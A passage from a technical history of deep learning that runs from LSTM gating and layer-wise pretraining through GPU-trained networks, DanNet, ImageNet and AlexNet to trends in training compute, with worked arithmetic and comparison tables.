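The gate is the output of a sigmoid unit, a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much the cell takes in. A second gate controls how much the rest of the network receives from the cell. The slope of the cell's new content with respect to its old content is exactly 1, so an error signal can travel back along the cell through 100 steps without shrinking. If each step multiplied the signal by 0.9, 0.003% of it would be left, and a factor of 1.1 would multiply it by 14,000.

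LSTM dealt with depth in time. An ordinary layered network has no memory cells, and its designers looked for other remedies.

### Training one layer at a time

In 2006 Geoffrey Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh avoided sending an error signal through an untrained network at all. Their building block was a simplified Boltzmann machine, the kind of network Hinton had preferred to backpropagation in the 1980s. It has a layer of inputs x and a layer of hidden units h, with connections only between the two layers. The inputs determine the probability that each hidden unit switches on, through a sigmoid of its weighted sum, and the hidden units can reconstruct the inputs in the same way through the same weights. The learning rule is

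change in w = η × (how often x and h are on together for real data − how often for reconstructions)

If a pixel and a hidden unit are on together in 60% of the real images and 40% of the reconstructions, the weight between them rises by 0.2η, where η is the learning rate. The rule needs no labels, and a single round of reconstruction is enough in practice, which removed much of the sampling that made the original Boltzmann machine slow.

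Once the first layer can reconstruct its inputs well, the program freezes it and trains a second layer on the hidden units' outputs, then repeats the process for each higher layer. Ordinary backpropagation can then adjust the whole stack, whose lower layers already respond to strokes and edges. The method resembles Ivakhnenko's of 1965, except that he trained each layer to predict the final answer rather than to reconstruct its input.

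Also in 2006, Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov reached 1.2% error on MNIST with pretraining followed by backpropagation. They built in no knowledge of images and did slightly better than the support vector machine, which had 1.4% error. Layer-wise pretraining brought deep networks back into fashion, and many researchers concluded that these networks needed it.

### Better starting weights and straight-line units

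Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal asked in 2010 why backpropagation from random weights did so badly. In a real network each unit adds up the signals from all n units above it. If the weights are random, with both signs and a standard deviation of σ, many of the contributions cancel, and the total is typically about σ√n times as large as one signal. Each layer therefore multiplies the error signal by roughly

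f′ × σ × √n

A sigmoid removes at least three-quarters of the backward signal. The hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, is a similar S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1 and has a slope of 1 in the middle, so with tanh units a σ of 1/√n keeps the signal steady. The same argument for the forward pass uses the number of inputs from below, and Glorot and Bengio's rule sets n to the average of the two counts.

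The usual method at the time drew each initial weight uniformly from between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs to the layer. These weights have a standard deviation of only 0.58/√n, so the signal shrinks to 0.58 of its size at each layer and to about a tenth after four. The new rule cut the error of a tanh network with five hidden layers from 27% to 16% on a set of drawn shapes, but only from 1.76% to 1.64% on MNIST.

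The rectified linear unit (ReLU) has a slope of 1 for every positive sum of its inputs, however large, and 0 for every negative sum. During backpropagation, the error signal therefore passes through active units without being weakened by the slope, and stops at inactive ones. Kunihiko Fukushima had used such units in 1969, but they became popular only around 2010.

### Convolutions as matrix products, 2006

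While these remedies were appearing, other researchers were making backpropagation faster. Kumar Chellapilla, Sidd Puri and Patrice Simard of Microsoft built the earliest convolutional network on a graphics card that Raschka lists in *What are the first successful convolutional neural networks trained on a GPU?* Simard and others had trained a multilayer perceptron on a card at Microsoft in 2005. The convolutional network paper, *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing* (2006), relies on turning a convolution into a matrix product.

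The earlier example slid the kernel (−1, 1) along the pixels 0 0 1 1 0. The program can instead copy each pair of neighbouring pixels into a row of its own:

| Row | Pixels | Sum with the kernel (−1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1, 0 | −1 |

The four rows form a matrix, and several kernels placed side by side form another. The method uses more memory because it stores eight numbers instead of the original five pixels, but any well-tuned matrix routine can now multiply the two matrices.

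On an ordinary processor, such a routine made training 2.4 to 3 times as fast. The graphics card made it 3.1 to 4.1 times as fast, so it was only about a third faster than a well-written program on an ordinary processor. The card still ran pixel shaders, which required workarounds that Puri (2007) describes in a patent application, *Training convolutional neural networks on graphics processing units*. Like the 2005 program, Puri's program split long sums over several drawings. It also drew one triangle that covered the whole picture, to minimize the work done by the chip's other stages. Each drawing added a fixed overhead, so Puri merged formulas algebraically to reduce the number of drawings. A summary by the education site OpenGenus reports that one network had 133,780 weights and that test errors were under 1.2%.

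### A hundred million weights, 2009

CUDA brought much larger speed-ups. Krizhevsky (2009) describes a small project at the University of Toronto in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Object Classification in CUDA*, in which he ran convolutions 125 to 156 times as fast as on a 2.4 GHz Core 2 Duo processor. His network had a single convolutional layer with 64 kernels and took about 20 minutes to train on 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. It classified 58% of new pictures correctly, compared with about 50% for a plain network with 10,000 hidden units. His best result by other methods was about 65%, so the speed had not yet led to better accuracy.

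At Stanford, Raina, Madhavan and Ng used CUDA for pretraining in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (2009). Published pretrained networks had between 1.6 and 3.8 million weights, and the group wanted to reach 100 million. They compared training times for one million examples on a GeForce GTX 280, a gaming card with 240 processors and a gigabyte of memory, and on a dual-core 3.16 GHz processor running a highly tuned matrix library.

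| Inputs × hidden units | Weights | Dual-core processor | GTX 280 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 576 × 1,024 | 0.6 million | 497 s | 38.6 s | 12.9× |
| 1,024 × 4,096 | 4 million | 2,987 s | 184 s | 16.2× |
| 2,304 × 16,000 | 37 million | 93,586 s | 1,376 s | 68.0× |
| 4,096 × 11,008 | 45 million | 125,381 s | 1,726 s | 72.6× |

The largest job took 35 hours on the processor and 29 minutes on the card. But most of the jump in speedup from 16 to 68 comes from the processor slowing down. Between the second and third rows, the number of weights grows ninefold and the card's time about sevenfold, but the processor's time grows 31-fold, probably because it was waiting for memory.

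Moving data between the PC and the graphics card could have cancelled out the card's speed advantage. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices took about 20 milliseconds, but only 0.5% of that time was arithmetic, and the rest was data transfer. Raina and colleagues therefore kept the weights on the card and sent over the training examples in large blocks, as Microsoft's group had done in 2005.

They also set up a network with four hidden layers and 96 million weights, in which each patch of the image fed its own group of hidden units. The speed-up for this network was only about tenfold, because the computation used many small matrices. They measured only running time, so the experiment shows that pretraining a network of this size had become practical, but not whether it recognised images better than a smaller one.

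Tramel attributes the gap between Microsoft's threefold speed-up and Stanford's seventyfold one to CUDA and newer Nvidia cards. Network size also matters, since Stanford's speed-up on its smallest network was thirteenfold.

### Old backpropagation and distorted digits, 2010

Dan Cireşan, Ueli Meier, Luca Maria Gambardella and Schmidhuber, at the Swiss research institute IDSIA, asked whether pretraining was necessary. They suspected that deep multilayer perceptrons might just need more training time. They used plain backpropagation, updating the weights after every image, without convolutions, pretraining or momentum. The units used a scaled tanh activation function, and the weights started at random values between −0.05 and 0.05.

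The program expanded the training data by randomly deforming all 60,000 MNIST digits before each pass. It rotated, stretched and slanted them, and applied wavy distortions that imitate an unsteady hand. The network was therefore rarely trained on the same image twice and could not memorise the training set, although it had up to 200 weights for every original digit.

A GTX 280 graphics card ran the network about 40 times as fast as a 2.66 GHz processor. The processor times in the table are the card's times multiplied by 40.

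| Units in the hidden layers | Weights | Card | Processor | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, 500 | 1.34 million | 23 hours | 39 days | 0.49% |
| 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 3.26 million | 44 hours | 74 days | 0.46% |
| 2,000, 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 6.69 million | 67 hours | 111 days | 0.41% |
| 2,500, 2,000, 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 12.11 million | 115 hours | 191 days | 0.35% |
| nine layers of 1,000 | 8.86 million | 108 hours | 180 days | 0.44% |

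The best previous error rates were 0.39%, from a convolutional network with pretraining, and 0.40%, from one without. An error rate of 0.35% means 35 mistakes in 10,000 digits, against 39 for the previous best. Cireşan and colleagues call this improvement significant, but a difference of four digits could easily be luck. A safer conclusion is that an old and simple method had caught up with the complicated ones. The network's second guess was right for 30 of its 35 mistakes, and many of the digits it got wrong were ambiguous.

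Schmidhuber recalls that a reviewer called the paper a "wake-up call to the machine learning community". A year later, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) combined several such networks and reached an error rate of 0.31%.

### DanNet, 2011

The same institute then built a fast convolutional network, later named DanNet after Dan Cireşan. *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) describes the program, which ran on GTX 480 and GTX 580 cards. It differed from LeNet-5 mainly in using max-pooling, which keeps only the largest output in each small square of a feature map instead of averaging the outputs as LeNet-5 did.

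A graphics card trained small networks 10 times faster than a well-compiled program on an ordinary processor, and the largest networks more than 60 times faster. One pass through NORB, a set of stereo photographs of toys, took 35 minutes instead of more than 35 hours. A network usually needed about five passes, so an experiment took an afternoon instead of a week, and the group could repeat it 100 times from different random weights. The best of those networks got 1.72% of the test pictures wrong and the worst 3.69%, a difference that could not be seen from a single run.

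The average error on NORB was 2.53%, down from a previous record of 2.87%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it was 19.51%, down from 20.40%. On MNIST it was 0.35%.

Depth also seemed to help learning, contrary to what people expected. A network with seven hidden layers misclassified 2.42% of the MNIST test digits after one pass and 0.48% after 17, compared with 4.71% and 0.68% for a network with four.

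DanNet won two contests in 2011, one in May for recognising Chinese handwriting and one in August for recognising photographs of traffic signs. Schmidhuber's anniversary essay *2011* (2021) gives DanNet's error rate on the traffic signs as 0.56%, compared with an average of 1.16% for human test subjects. An entry from LeCun's team made about three times as many mistakes as DanNet. Schmidhuber's earlier timeline, *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013), adds that the best method without neural networks made six times as many as DanNet. Schmidhuber ran the winning laboratory and is arguing for its priority, but the contest's organisers set the test. He calls the result "superhuman", which is fair for cropped pictures of traffic signs but not for anything broader.

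### Speech recognition

In Toronto, Abdel-rahman Mohamed, George Dahl and Hinton applied pretrained deep networks to speech recognition. Recognisers of the time had one component that rated how well each short stretch of sound matched each possible speech sound, and another that combined the ratings into a likely sequence. The Toronto group replaced the first component with a pretrained deep network, which they trained on Nvidia cards. They tested it on TIMIT, a collection of sentences that 630 Americans had read aloud. In 2009 their network got 23.0% of the speech sounds wrong, and a later version with more layers got 20.7% wrong. The best earlier systems had error rates of around 23% to 24%.

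TIMIT is small, and a good score on it did not guarantee good results on real conversation. In 2011 Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu of Microsoft trained a network with seven hidden layers of 2,048 units on 309 hours of telephone calls. It got 18.5% of the words wrong, compared with 27.4% for a well-tuned conventional system. This gain was far larger than the four digits on MNIST, and it came on a problem that companies were already paying people to solve. Pretraining contributed little, since the same network trained from random weights came within half a percentage point.

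### Was pretraining a substitute for computing power?

Cireşan and colleagues concluded from their record that hardware progress "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software". On this reading, researchers had needed pretraining because their computers were too slow to train a deep network the ordinary way. The training time of the smallest network in the 2010 table supports this view. They estimated that processors were at least 20 times slower in 1998, when LeCun's team first tested multilayer perceptrons on MNIST, so the network's 39 days of processor time would then have been more than two years.

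Pretraining makes more sense as a substitute for labelled examples than for computing power, since it uses a great deal of computing power itself. Raina and colleagues wrote that it took several days on an ordinary processor even for modest networks. When Glorot, Antoine Bordes and Bengio trained tanh networks on the undistorted MNIST digits in 2011, pretraining cut the error from 1.57% to 1.16%. Distorting the digits helped more. The 2003 network with 800 hidden units got 1.6% wrong after training on the original digits and 0.7% wrong after training on distorted ones. Graphics cards made it fast to train on an endless supply of distorted digits, so computing power replaced pretraining by allowing networks to train on more labelled examples.

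Technique also mattered, although the experiment was presented as doing without it. Starting weights between −0.05 and 0.05 have a standard deviation of 0.029, and the group's stretched tanh has a slope of 1.14 in the middle. In the network with nine layers of 1,000 units, each layer multiplies the error signal by about 1.14 × 0.029 × √1,000, or 1.04. The true figure is somewhat lower, because units away from the middle of the curve have smaller slopes, but the signal still gets through the network. Glorot and Bengio's rule gives almost the same range for layers of this size, −0.055 to 0.055.

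With sigmoids and the same weights, each layer would have multiplied the signal by at most 0.23. Less than a hundred-thousandth of it would have passed from the ninth hidden layer to the first, and no graphics card of 2010 could have made up for that loss. LeCun's group had recommended both remedies, the stretched tanh and starting weights matched to the size of the layer, in 1998.

Wide layers also helped preserve the signal. In layers of 100 units, which would have suited an older computer, starting weights of −0.05 to 0.05 multiply the signal by 0.33 at each layer, leaving about one part in 7,000 after eight layers. A researcher who tried nine narrow layers with these weights on a slow machine would have concluded that depth did not work, even though the problem was the starting weights. Faster hardware could hide this mistake by making wider layers practical.

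Hardware explains the results with ReLUs less easily. On NORB, Glorot, Bordes and Bengio's tanh networks misclassified 19.3% of the pictures without pretraining and 17.7% with it, while their ReLU networks misclassified 16.4% without pretraining and 16.5% with it. Changing the activation function took no extra computing time, and it reduced errors more than pretraining had. However, Schmidhuber argues that ReLUs helped but weren't needed to win contests, and DanNet's wins with tanh support this.

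In DanNet's tests on CIFAR-10, shifting the training pictures by up to 5% cut the error from 28.9% to 20.3% and lengthened a pass from 93 seconds to 111. Tripling the number of feature maps then lengthened it to 532 seconds but cut the error by less than one percentage point. The group could learn which changes mattered only because it could test so many.

So pretraining was compensating for several shortages at once, and slow hardware made the others hard to notice. Graphics cards did not remove the shortage of labelled pictures. NORB's training set has just five toys in each class, and the networks learned them within a few passes and then did badly on toys they had not seen. Turning, shifting or stretching the photographs only hides the shortage, because it adds more pictures of the same toys.

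## AlexNet, 2012

The shortage of labelled pictures ended with ImageNet, a collection that Fei-Fei Li, now a professor at Stanford University, began in 2006. She wanted photographs for every noun in the English language. In 2012 AlexNet, a convolutional network trained on part of the collection, won ImageNet's yearly contest by such a wide margin that most researchers in computer vision changed their methods within two years.

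### Fourteen million labelled photographs

Li's group took its categories from WordNet, a database that groups English synonyms into sets and places each set under a broader one, so that whippets come under dogs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the group then found the pictures. It sent the names of each category to several image search engines. Each engine returned at most a few hundred to a thousand results per query, so the group also added broader words to the queries ("whippet dog", "whippet greyhound") and translated the names into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian.

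Search engines return many wrong pictures, so people had to check every one. Li paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to read a definition and mark the pictures that fitted it. Several people voted on each picture. A few votes were enough to confirm a cat, but a Burmese cat might need five. At least ten people therefore voted on a sample from each category first, and the group used their answers to work out how much agreement that category needed. Independent checkers found that 99.7% of the labels they sampled were correct.

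By 2014 ImageNet had 14,197,122 pictures in 21,841 categories. Nobody could have built it in 1990, because the pictures came from the web and the labels from an online labour market. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, a history of AI research, Koch and Peterson (2024) add that this market let researchers pay less than the minimum wage, and that no university could have done the project otherwise.

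The contest started in 2010 with about 1.2 million training pictures in 1,000 categories. PASCAL VOC, the contest it was modelled on, had about 20,000 pictures in 20 categories that year. A program could name five categories for each test picture and was counted correct if one of them matched the label. Random guessing would be wrong 99.5% of the time.

The winners got 28.2% wrong in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. They described each image with hand-designed formulas, based for instance on the directions of edges in small patches, and trained a simple classifier on the results. The University of Amsterdam team, which came second in 2011, trained support vector machines on a graphics card and got 31.0% wrong. In 2012 the best entry of this kind got 26.2% wrong, slightly worse than the 2011 winner. The organisers had changed some categories in between, so the comparison is loose, but these methods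 had clearly stopped improving much.

### Eight layers on two game cards

Ilya Sutskever, a graduate student of Hinton's in Toronto, believed that neural networks would keep improving as they got more data. In 2011 he persuaded a fellow student, Alex Krizhevsky, to train one on ImageNet. Krizhevsky already had a fast CUDA program for convolutional networks, which he had used on small photographs. *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025) reports that Krizhevsky trained the network in his bedroom at his parents' house, on a computer with two Nvidia cards.

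Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described the network in a 2012 paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. The network's input is a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. The table shows the number of weights (including biases) and multiply-adds in millions, calculated from the layer sizes in the paper and rounded.

| Layer | Type | Units | Weights | Multiply-adds per picture |
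|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 kernels, 11 × 11 | 290,400 | 0.03 | 105 |
| 2 | 256 kernels, 5 × 5 | 186,624 | 0.31 | 224 |
| 3 | 384 kernels, 3 × 3 | 64,896 | 0.89 | 150 |
| 4 | 384 kernels, 3 × 3 | 64,896 | 0.66 | 112 |
| 5 | 256 kernels, 3 × 3 | 43,264 | 0.44 | 75 |
| 6 | Fully connected | 4,096 | 37.75 | 38 |
| 7 | Fully connected | 4,096 | 16.78 | 17 |
| 8 | One unit per category | 1,000 | 4.10 | 4 |
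| Total | | 659,272 | 60.97 | 724 |

Each first-layer kernel covers 11 × 11 pixels in three colours and has 363 weights and a bias. It moves across the image four pixels at a time, producing a 55 × 55 map. Max-pooling over 3 × 3 squares, spaced two positions apart, follows the first, second and fifth layers and shrinks the maps to 27, then 13, then 6 positions across. The first two layers also have a normalization step, which reduces a unit's output when units in neighbouring maps respond strongly at the same place.

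The fifth layer leaves 256 maps of 6 × 6, or 9,216 numbers, each connected to every unit of the sixth layer, which has 62% of the network's weights. Because the convolutional layers share weights, they have 4% of the total but do 92% of the arithmetic.

All the hidden units are ReLUs. The last layer turns its 1,000 sums into probabilities,

probability of category i = e^(sum i) ÷ (e^(sum 1) + … + e^(sum 1,000))

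and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct category.

Each card, a GeForce GTX 580, had 3 gigabytes of memory. The weights needed only about a quarter of a gigabyte, but the program also had to store the output of every unit for all 128 pictures in a batch, along with the slopes and the previous weight changes. In slides for the contest, which have the same title as the paper, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) put the total at about 2 gigabytes on each of the two cards, which together was more than one card could hold.

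Krizhevsky put half of the kernels on each of two graphics cards. Units in the third layer and in the fully connected layers receive signals from both cards, but those in the second, fourth and fifth layers receive signals only from the card they are on. This cut the traffic between the cards and the number of multiply-adds. As an odd side effect, in every run the first-layer kernels on one card came to respond mostly to edges regardless of colour, while those on the other responded to colours.

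The update rule was the momentum rule of 1986 with one more term:

new change = 0.9 × (previous change) − η × (slope of the loss + 0.0005 × weight)

The extra term, weight decay, pulls every weight slightly towards zero. Krizhevsky started with the learning rate η at 0.01 and divided it by ten whenever the error on held-out pictures stopped falling, which happened three times. The 90 passes through the training set took five to six days.

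### Training compute

Training AlexNet took about 2.2 billion multiply-adds per image, at three for each of its 724 million connections. Over 90 passes through 1.28 million images, that comes to 2.5 × 10¹⁷ multiply-adds, or 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The group's slides give 630 million connections, which would lower the total by 13%. Training lasted five and a half days, so the two graphics cards averaged about 10¹² FLOP/s, roughly a third of their combined peak.

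Training AlexNet took almost nine million times as many multiply-adds as training the zip-code network of 1989, which took 2.9 × 10¹⁰. Each picture needed about 12,500 times as much arithmetic as a zip-code digit, and the program processed nearly 700 times as many pictures, counting repeats. The next table shows how long AlexNet's training would have taken at the speeds earlier machines reached when training earlier networks.

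| Machine | Multiply-adds per second | Time to train AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Sun-4/260 workstation, 1989 | 0.11 million | 70,000 years |
| 200 MHz processor, 1998 | 2–7 million | 1,100–4,000 years |
| GeForce 6800 Ultra, 2005 | 700 million | 11 years |
| Two GTX 580s, 2012 | 530 billion | 5–6 days |

The 2005 figure of 11 years is too high, because Microsoft's program used only a few per cent of the card's peak speed. A better program might have cut it to one or two. Memory would still have been a problem, and ImageNet did not exist yet.

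### The contest result and the paper's tests

The Toronto team entered as "SuperVision" and got 15.3% of the test pictures wrong, against 26.2% for the runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo. The winning entry averaged seven networks, two of which had first trained on all of ImageNet, about 15 million pictures. An average of five networks trained only on the contest's data got 16.4% wrong. The 16.4% figure is the fairer comparison, and it still leaves a gap of 9,800 pictures in a test of 100,000. The organisers kept the test labels secret, so nobody could tune a program on them.

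A single network had an error rate of 18.2%. The group changed one thing at a time to find out which parts of the design helped. The table gives the reduction in error, in percentage points, for a network's first guess and for its top five guesses.

| Change | First guess | Best five |
|---|---|---|
| Two cards instead of one, with more kernels | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Normalization | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Pooling squares that overlap | 0.4 | 0.3 |
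| Random shifts in colour during training | over 1 | not given |
| Averaging over ten crops of each test picture | 1.5 | 1.3 |

None of these alone comes close to explaining the eight-point lead. The four measured on the five-guess score total 4.0 points, so if the effects add, a plain version would have got about 22% wrong and still won.

Depth also mattered, since removing any one of the middle convolutional layers raised the error rate of the network's first guess by about two percentage points, although each layer holds only around 1% of the weights. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, a four-layer network with ReLUs reached 25% training error six times faster than the same network with tanh units. The group wrote that it could not have experimented with such large networks without ReLUs.

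The effects of dropout and enlarged data are harder to measure, because the paper gives no error rate without them. The program cut random 224 × 224 patches out of 256 × 256 pictures and mirrored half of them, which gives 2,048 versions of each picture. The group said that without this it would have had to use much smaller networks to avoid overfitting, which is learning the training pictures so closely that the network does badly on new ones. Dropout, which switched off half the units in the first two fully connected layers at each training step, also reduced overfitting but roughly doubled the number of steps needed. The network had 61 million weights and 1.28 million training pictures, or about 48 weights per picture, so it is plausible that both methods were essential.

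### What was old and what was new

By 1990 researchers already had most of AlexNet's ingredients, including backpropagation, shared kernels, momentum, weight decay and Fukushima's rectified units (ReLUs), though nobody was training deep networks with ReLUs yet. Koch and Peterson call AlexNet "not theoretically novel" and nearly identical in architecture to LeCun's network of 1989. They are right about the general design, but they undervalue dropout, which Hinton's group had only just invented, and the work of fitting a network this large onto two GPUs.

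Programmable graphics cards dated from 2007 and ImageNet from 2009. A team with both, but only the techniques of 1990, would probably still have beaten the runner-up's 26% error rate, given the size of AlexNet's margin, though nobody seems to have run the experiment. Training with tanh units would have taken about a month instead of less than a week, which is slow but feasible. Overfitting would have been the bigger problem, and without dropout the network might have had to be much smaller.

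### Hinton's list of what had been missing

In *The ups and downs of back propagation*, an online lecture from 2012, Hinton explained the delay by saying that in the 1990s computers had been thousands of times too slow, labelled datasets hundreds of times too small, and starting weights typically too small as well. He also recalled that in 1995 Larry Jackel of Bell Labs bet that by 2000 people would understand why large networks trained with backpropagation worked, while Vladimir Vapnik, known for the support vector machine, bet that by 2005 nobody would be using them. Both lost, and Hinton thought the obstacle had been practical all along.

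Course slides from the University of Waterloo reproduce a later version of this list, with bigger numbers and a fourth item. In this version, datasets were thousands of times too small, computers were millions of times too slow, the starting weights were "stupid", and the activation function was wrong.

Of Hinton's points, the one about speed is best supported by the arithmetic. The two graphics cards trained AlexNet 4.7 million times as fast as the Sun workstation trained the zip-code network, and about 75,000 to 260,000 times as fast as the 1998 processor could have. Hinton's first estimate was therefore too low, and his second is about right for the 1980s.

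The first estimate was closer on data. ImageNet's training set had 176 times as many examples as the zip-code set and 21 times as many as MNIST, though each picture was far larger. Still, there is strong evidence that data mattered. A network trained on 1.28 million pictures still overfitted badly. A single network trained first on the whole of ImageNet had an error of 16.6%, compared with 18.2% for one without that training, although the pretrained network also had an extra layer. In 2017, Communications of the ACM reprinted the AlexNet paper with a new epilogue that called Li's dataset "the essential missing ingredient".

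The case that careful starting weights mattered is weaker, at least for AlexNet. Krizhevsky drew every weight at random with a standard deviation of 0.01, regardless of layer size, and did not follow the rule that Glorot and Bengio had published two years earlier. By the formula behind that rule, the error signal shrinks to about a fiftieth of its size between the seventh layer and the first, leaving aside pooling and normalization, but the network still learned. Sigmoids would have cut the signal by a further factor of at least 4,096, making careful starting weights vital. Bad starting weights did hurt earlier networks, but ReLUs made networks much less sensitive to them.

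The paper's evidence for its activation function, the ReLU, is that it cut training time sixfold compared with tanh units. This mattered because Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting and retraining the network. At five or six days a run, one machine could complete about 65 full runs in a year, compared with 11 if the network had used tanh units.

Hinton's list leaves out what other people believed. According to the 2017 prologue, a leading vision conference had rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks and so, in the reviewers' opinion, gave no insight into how to design a vision system. A result on a test the reviewers already respected changed that opinion, which faster computers alone would not have done.

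### The objection that DanNet came first

Schmidhuber's group had won image contests before AlexNet, four by Hsu's count, with DanNet, a deep network trained on GPUs. AlexNet was therefore not the first deep network to win an image contest, or the first to do so on a GPU. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton cited the group's work and noted that their own two-GPU design somewhat resembled one of its networks.

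The Swiss group behind DanNet was using the GTX 580 in 2011, a year before Krizhevsky used the same card, but it did not train on ImageNet. Its contests used smaller datasets, and according to Hsu, results on those could not change the field. Vision researchers could regard traffic signs as a special case, but they had competed on ImageNet for two years with their best methods and knew how hard it had been to reach a 26% error rate.

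### How vision changed its methods

Krizhevsky presented the network at a computer vision conference in Florence in October 2012. Hsu writes that veteran researchers there were not convinced, though LeCun, who was in the room, called it a turning point.

The doubts did not last. The 2013 contest drew 24 teams, more than the previous three years combined, and Russakovsky and colleagues report that the vast majority used deep convolutional networks. In 2014, almost all of the 36 teams did. The winning error rate fell to 11.7% in 2013 and 6.7% in 2014. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives later rates of 3.57% in 2015, below the roughly 5% of a trained person, and 2.25% in 2017, after which the organisers ended the classification contest.

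Koch and Peterson studied AI research more widely, estimating how often papers on different machine-learning methods appeared between 1993 and 2018. Publications on neural networks rose sharply in 2013. Work on alternatives such as support vector machines and Bayesian models stayed roughly level, so its share of the fast-growing field shrank. The Computer History Museum's *CHM Makes AlexNet Source Code Available to the Public* (2025) therefore goes too far in stating that almost all machine-learning researchers switched to neural networks. Hsu limits the claim to leading papers in computer vision, where it fits.

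Koch and Peterson's explanation has two parts. First, neural networks gained more than other methods from graphics cards and large datasets. The Amsterdam team's 2011 result fits this, since the team had both and still finished well behind AlexNet's later score. Second, once a field judges work mainly by its score on a shared test, or benchmark, the safest plan for a researcher is to make small improvements to the current best method. Koch and Peterson think this made AI research very productive but also too narrow, because explainability and efficiency don't raise the score.

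The same habit had let an unpopular method win. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson argues that without benchmarks such as ImageNet, the field might have taken many more years to accept deep learning, or might never have accepted it. LeCun's rejected paper is a small piece of evidence for this view, since reviewers could dismiss an approach they disliked much more easily than a lead of 9,800 pictures.

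### The source code

In 2020 Hsu, a curator at the Computer History Museum in California, asked Krizhevsky whether the museum could publish the original program. Krizhevsky referred him to Hinton, because Google owned the code, having bought the company that Krizhevsky, Hinton and Sutskever founded. After five years of negotiations, the museum released the 2012 version in March 2025. Hinton, a Nobel laureate, told the museum that Sutskever thought they should do the project and Krizhevsky made it work.

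Google's staff had to help identify the right version because there had been many. The programs called AlexNet that circulate online are often reconstructions from the paper, which leaves room for error. The 2012 slides give 253,440 units in the first layer, while the 2017 reprint gives 290,400. The second figure assumes 55 kernel positions in each direction, but an 11-pixel kernel moving four pixels at a time across 224 pixels fits only 54. To get 55, anyone rebuilding the network from the paper has to choose between using a slightly larger picture and adding a border of blank pixels.

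## Training with more and more compute, 2012 to now

AlexNet's training took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Five years later, the London company DeepMind used about 300,000 times as much to train AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Chips had become faster, but by far less than that. Companies had begun to train single networks on hundreds and then thousands of chips, and researchers started to measure how quickly training compute was growing and how much the extra compute improved results.

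### How fast training compute grew

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez made the best-known measurement, OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018). They estimated each system's training compute either by counting the operations in the network and multiplying by the number of training examples and passes, or from the number of GPUs and days of training, assuming that the chips ran at about a third of their peak speed. The methods agree well where both work. For AlexNet, the first gave 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and the second 5.0 × 10¹⁷. The study included systems that were well known, used a lot of compute for their time and had enough published detail. A line fitted to these 15 systems showed training compute doubling every 3.4 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

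An addendum extended the analysis back to the perceptron. From 1959 to 2012, training compute doubled about every two years, as did the number of transistors on a chip (Moore's law). The trend hardly changed during the years when neural networks were out of favour. Researchers apparently used whatever computing an ordinary budget would buy until 2012, after which the budgets grew.

Between 2012 and 2014 most large results used one to eight GPUs. From 2014 to 2016 they used 10 to 100, but extra GPUs brought diminishing returns. Researchers usually split a larger batch among the chips, which gave a more accurate estimate of the slope but did not allow much longer steps. Around 2016 they got past this limit on some problems with methods such as very large batches and self-play, in which thousands of games can run at once. OpenAI attributed most of the growth in compute to the use of more chips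 in parallel and to people's willingness to pay for them.

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected 123 systems and found slower growth.

| Period | Systems in the fit | Doubling time | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010, all systems | 19 | 21.3 months | 17–29 months |
| 2010–2022, ordinary systems | 72 | 5.7 months | 4–9 months |
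| Late 2015–2022, very large systems | 16 | 9.9 months | 8–17 months |

The third row begins with AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, and contains models from a few rich companies that used around 100 times as much compute as other systems of their time. This gap explains most of the disagreement. OpenAI's 15 systems start with AlexNet, which used an ordinary amount of compute, and end with AlphaGo Zero, which used a very large amount, so a single line through both groups includes the gap between them as well as the growth over time. At a doubling every 5.7 months, compute would have grown about 1,900-fold over the 62 months that OpenAI's figures imply. Multiplying by 100 for the gap gives 190,000, not far from OpenAI's 300,000.

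Comparing only the largest systems leads to the opposite error. In 2021 Lyzhov concluded that growth had stalled, because the biggest run of 2020, OpenAI's language model GPT-3, took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. Sevilla and colleagues admit that they first picked out the very large systems by eye and found a statistical rule for the choice afterwards, so the split into two trends is less certain than the overall acceleration around 2010.

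In a newer estimate, Sevilla and Roldán (2024) found that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, doubling every 5.9 months. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) use that figure in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, their study of the value of better methods.

### Why transformers suit parallel chips

Until 2017 the usual network for language was recurrent, often an LSTM. It processes a text one word at a time:

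new state = f(W × old state + U × new word)

In a recurrent network, each state depends on the one before it, so a text of 1,000 words takes 1,000 small matrix products in a row, however many processors are available. A program can train on many texts at once, but it has to store all their states, and memory soon runs out.

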